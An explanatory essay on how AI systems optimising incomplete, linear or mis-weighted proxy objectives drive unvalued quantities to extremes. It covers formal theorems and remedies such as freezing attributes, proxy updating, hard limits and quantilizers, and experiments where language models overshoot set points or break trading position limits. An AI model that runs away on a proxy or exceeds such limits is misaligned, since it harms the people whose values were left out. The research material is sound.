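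The remark that people most often cite for this worry comes from *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org by Russell (2014). It is about a slightly different problem, in which a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

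This remark doesn't require the objective to be linear. *Edge instantiation*, an article that builds on it, gives the example of a system that maximises the number of smiling faces. The plan with the most smiles makes them as small as possible, because nobody specified their size. Giving the system diminishing returns to smiles wouldn't help, since the plan that maximises the number of smiles also maximises the square root of that number. A reward can therefore pose the danger of constant marginal value without the danger of leaving something out, and vice versa.

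### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of Russell's remark in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. A function C measures the use of shared resources and also increases with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value.

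The person acts through a robot but can describe only some of the attributes to it. The robot receives a proxy objective that depends only on these attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the listed attributes. If the world settles at a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

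The theorem covers concave proxies as well as linear ones. Under a concave proxy, each additional unit of a listed good may add less value than the last, but it still adds more than a unit of an unlisted good, which the proxy values at zero. The theorem fails to apply only when the proxy stops rising, as it does with saturation or a homeostatic set point. Suppose the robot has ten units to divide and its proxy counts at most four of A and three of B. The robot then has no reason to take the last three units from other uses, but also no reason to leave them there.

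Suppose the diner's ten units are divisible and can also go to a third use, c. The true value is now 3√a + 2√b + 2√c.

| Objective that the system maximises | a | b | c | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3√a + 2√b + 2√c | 5.29 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 13.04 |
| 3√a + 2√b | 6.92 | 3.08 | 0 | 11.40 |
| 3a + 2b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.49 |
| 3a + 2b + 2c | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.49 |

The concave proxy that omits c does better than the linear one because it keeps some of B, but both leave c at zero. If c is drinking water and the diner needs at least one unit to survive, both are disastrous and the difference between 11.40 and 9.49 is irrelevant. Diminishing returns protect variety only among the goods included in the reward. The last row shows the opposite failure. There, a linear reward includes c and correctly weights the first unit of each good relative to the others, but maximizing it still yields no c.

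### How bad it can get

An attribute can reach its floor without catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may even be optimal, and in the table, losing all of c leaves the diner only 1.64 worse off if the system divides the rest well. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit within the set. Then, for any u, optimising any incomplete proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 eventually leaves the person with no more than u, provided that the floor of an unlisted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if this guarantee applies to every such proxy, the sets must be compact.

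The proof of the main direction starts with the states worth at least u. One of them has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state, the robot can lower an unlisted attribute and spend the freed resources on a listed one, if the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the maximum score for those states, and every state with a higher score is worth less than u.

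The harm depends heavily on the floor, the lowest level an attribute can reach. Suppose that each of three attributes, at level s, contributes −e^(−s) to the person's utility, and that the levels must add up to at most 10 but can be negative, as with debt. The best state has 3.33 of each and a utility of −0.11. If a proxy uses the right curve for the first two attributes but omits the third, and the floor is −5, the robot ends with 7.5, 7.5 and −5, for a utility of −148. With a floor of −10, the utility is −22,026. At a floor of −5, a linear proxy that favours the first attribute does about twice as much damage as the concave one, because it drives the second attribute to the floor as well.

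Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask which kinds of utility lead to this outcome. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i).

The sets are compact if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate functions of each attribute, and if every attribute uses some minimum amount of resources per unit. Sensitivity can fall because the person values further units less or because further units take more resources to produce.

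The person's own diminishing returns are therefore often the reason neglect does so much harm. If utility were a + b + c and all three drew equally on the same ten units, moving all of c's units to a and b would not lower utility.

### Freezing and updating

The paper's first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing unlisted attributes. Suppose the ten units start evenly divided, at 3.33 each, for a value of 12.78. With c frozen and 3√a + 2√b as the proxy, the robot raises the value to 12.96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this rule, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the proxy is the person's own utility function with the unlisted attributes held at their current levels. With a linear proxy, the robot moves all of B's share to A even when c is frozen, and the value falls from 12.78 to 11.40.

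They concede that the rule is hard to apply, since the unlisted attributes are presumably many and unknown. The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of something unlisted for a tiny gain in something listed, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

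The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unlisted attributes only as far as its gains require. If the person then lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small changes that raise the proxy will also raise utility. This holds only close to the starting state, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to update the proxy before the robot moves too far.

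Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. At each step, the person lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. At the even split, A is the most sensitive, and B and C tie for the least. Raising A and lowering B gives A = 4.62, B = 2.05 and C = 3.33, for a utility of 12.96. C is now the least sensitive, so the next step raises A and lowers C. This gives A = 5.50, B = 2.05 and C = 2.45, for a utility of 13.03, just below the maximum of 13.04.

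This requires less of the person than specifying a complete utility function, but it still requires a lot. At each step, they must know which attributes matter most and least at the margin, including ones they might never have thought to mention. The robot must also not interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

### When a linear reward is harmless

Some writers doubt that optimisation leads to extremes as often as Russell suggested. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that his remark isn't obviously true when a system only has to bring variables to plausible values, not maximise them. But the post doesn't treat all non-maximising objectives as safe, and its title names variance minimisation as a dangerous one.

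*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which it won't in the real world. Uncertainty does make some extreme plans unattractive, since they may fail, but it doesn't by itself make a linear maximiser hedge. Suppose that whatever the diner's system spends on A either doubles or disappears, with equal probability. The average return is the same as before, so a linear system with weights of 3 and 2 still spends all ten units on A. A system maximising the average of 3√a + 2√b moves some of its budget to B, spending 5.29 units on A instead of 6.92. A system will be cautious only if its objective is concave or if extremes have a lower average payoff in its environment.

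Hard limits are a more dependable safeguard. If the kitchen has only seven meals of A, a linear reward that favours A leads to seven of A and three of B, which is the diner's own plan. The same approach works with three goods. Suppose a system maximises 3a + 2b but must choose at most six units of A and at least two of C. It chooses 6, 2 and 2, worth 13.01, only 0.03 below the maximum. The limits prevent an extreme allocation, as diminishing returns did in the concave objective. However, the designer has to know that C exists and roughly where to set the limits.

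Curved trade-offs can make limits unnecessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited so that the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, which means that raising an attribute uses more resources the higher it already is. The designers' values are linear, and a linear reward that includes all four attributes leads to 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers mistakenly double the weight on revenue, the system still chooses 3.78 of each of the other attributes, along with 7.56 of revenue, and the total falls only to 18.90.

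Leaving things out of the proxy is still harmful in this example. If the proxy is revenue plus quality, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14. A proxy that adds the square roots of revenue and quality leads to the same state.

Less thorough optimisation can help too. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and shifts resources from the second pair to the first, keeping the amounts within each pair equal. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls. Stopping there would be best, but a designer who measures only the proxy, revenue plus quality, sees it climb from 2 to 14.14 and cannot tell where the total peaked.

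Another way to limit optimisation is a quantilizer, a design by Taylor that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions instead of choosing the best one. For the diner's two foods, 176 of the 1,024 possible ten-meal sequences contain at least seven As. With a linear reward that favours A, a quantilizer that picks among these gives the diner 11.35 on average, compared with 9.49 from fully maximising the same reward. The quantilizer does better because balanced sequences far outnumber lopsided ones. If most plans were bad for the diner, picking among them at random would offer little protection.

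### Proxies that value everything

Listing every attribute avoids the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The paper responds in part to Neth, who argued that the earlier model considered only proxies that omit attributes. Neth suggested that proxies that depend on every attribute but are simpler than human values are just as worth studying.

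Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it, by any method and from any starting point, eventually brings expected human value down to η or below. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people value some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, at η or less.

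In the three-good example, the frontier contains every way of using all ten units. Its worst points are ten of B or ten of C, each worth 6.32. The linear proxy a + 2b + c gives all three goods positive weight, yet its maximum is ten of B, which is worse for the diner than the result of either proxy that left out c. The same wrong weights do much less harm in a concave proxy. Maximising √a + 2√b + √c gives 1.67 units of A, 6.67 of B and 1.67 of C, worth 11.62. Square roots don't make every choice of weights safe, since a large enough weight on B would bring A and C arbitrarily close to zero.

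Including every good in the proxy does rule out some outcomes. A proxy that rises with every good would never lead to the diner's worst feasible state, which is to have nothing at all. Cross and colleagues prove that reaching the worst state requires a feasible region of an unusual shape, with a state that is neither better nor worse in all respects than any other. In their more ordinary example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on both. Under some proxies that rise with both, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

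Cross and colleagues' other two models use different tests of alignment. In one, a railway system chooses among four settings of two switches. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A proxy can match these values for the first three settings and still assign 1 to the crash, so a system that passes three quarters of the test causes the crash. In the other model, states vary continuously and the proxy may differ from human values only rarely. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is, because one can always add a high, narrow spike at the worst state.

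The spike is unrelated to constant marginal value, and Cross and colleagues admit that it isn't a natural function for training to produce. They prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, and their models don't include one. They suggest that limiting optimisation, for example with quantilizers, may be safer than relying only on tests before deployment.

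### Experiments with language models

Most of this argument is mathematical, but *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to set points and account for diminishing returns over many consecutive decisions. The study ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At each step, the model received the current quantities and a reward in text, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

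The first task was to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. The second was to hold a single quantity near a target despite random changes, and the third had two such quantities, each with a target of 100. The fourth had two resources with no upper target. Each became less rewarding as its total grew, and a cap on consumption per step forced the model to divide its effort between them. The rewards had the right shape in every task, so a model that followed them would have stopped at the targets and balanced the two resources.

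Both models mostly succeeded with the single target. With two targets, they often let one quantity rise far above its target, although the quantities were independent and the model could have done nothing. The table shows four runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate different patterns.

| Task and model | Early behaviour | Later behaviour | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Small corrections to both | Up to 325 units of B in one step | B is 10,978 above its target |
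| Diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 of A and 7 of B | 10 of A and none of B from step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Diminishing returns with a hint to balance, GPT-4o mini | 5 of each | None of A and 10 of B from step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |
| Diminishing returns with a hint to balance, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of each | Alternates between 5 and 5, and 6 and 4 | Totals of 659 and 571 |

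These failures aren't equally serious. If the two resources were worth √A + √B, for instance, the second run would end with a value of 45.2, about 9% less than the 49.6 that an even split of the same total would give. Letting a quantity that should be 100 pass 11,000 is a serious failure by any reasonable measure.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes the project that grew out of a hackathon in early 2025 and preceded the paper. It reports that the hint notably improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures. Some trials went well to the end, but when a model did change to a failing pattern, it usually didn't recover, even though its context window was far from full.

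Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximisation when uncertain, drift into a different internal state during long, repetitive tasks, or have been shaped by training that added up several goals linearly. In support of the last explanation, they point out that one published method for training assistants combined helpfulness and harmlessness with linear weights. They propose training with concave utilities, which would make balancing the goals the best strategy.

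The evidence doesn't identify linear training as the cause. A linear sum with equal weights would allow a collapse into a single resource but wouldn't favour it. The run that ended far above its target looks more like copying. Apart from a few interruptions, the model consumed 15, 20, 25 and 30 units on successive steps, and was still adding five each time when it reached 325. Success with a single target is also evidence against a general tendency to maximise. To test the third explanation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with linear and concave objectives and compare them on the same tasks.

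The paper also gives no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averaging would hide the patterns, because failures begin at different steps and a collapse into A in one trial would cancel a collapse into B in another. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted the failed trials. Others could do so from the published logs. The two models were small even at the time and are now well behind the best systems, so the results show that such failures can happen, but not that current models have them.

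In a related test of newer models, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) measured how often eight language models in simulated economies broke a position limit, a cap on how much of an asset a trader may hold. In one of three settings for the agent's intent, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the limit in 2% of the cases in which they acted, GPT-5.4-mini in 92% and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. In another setting, none of the eight broke it. However, a hard cap is simpler than a set point or diminishing returns, and a model that observes a cap might still put all its effort into one goal while below it.

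Evidence from deployed systems is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that recommender systems which optimise engagement have contributed to clickbait, misinformation and addiction, but they attribute this to the gap between engagement and what people value. The objective omits things people value, and their theorem implies that using a concave function of engagement wouldn't fix that. To isolate the effect of constant marginal value, a company would have to run two recommenders that measure the same things and differ only in whether their objective is linear or concave. It would then have to compare them on outcomes that neither objective includes, such as how users feel months later about their time on the service.
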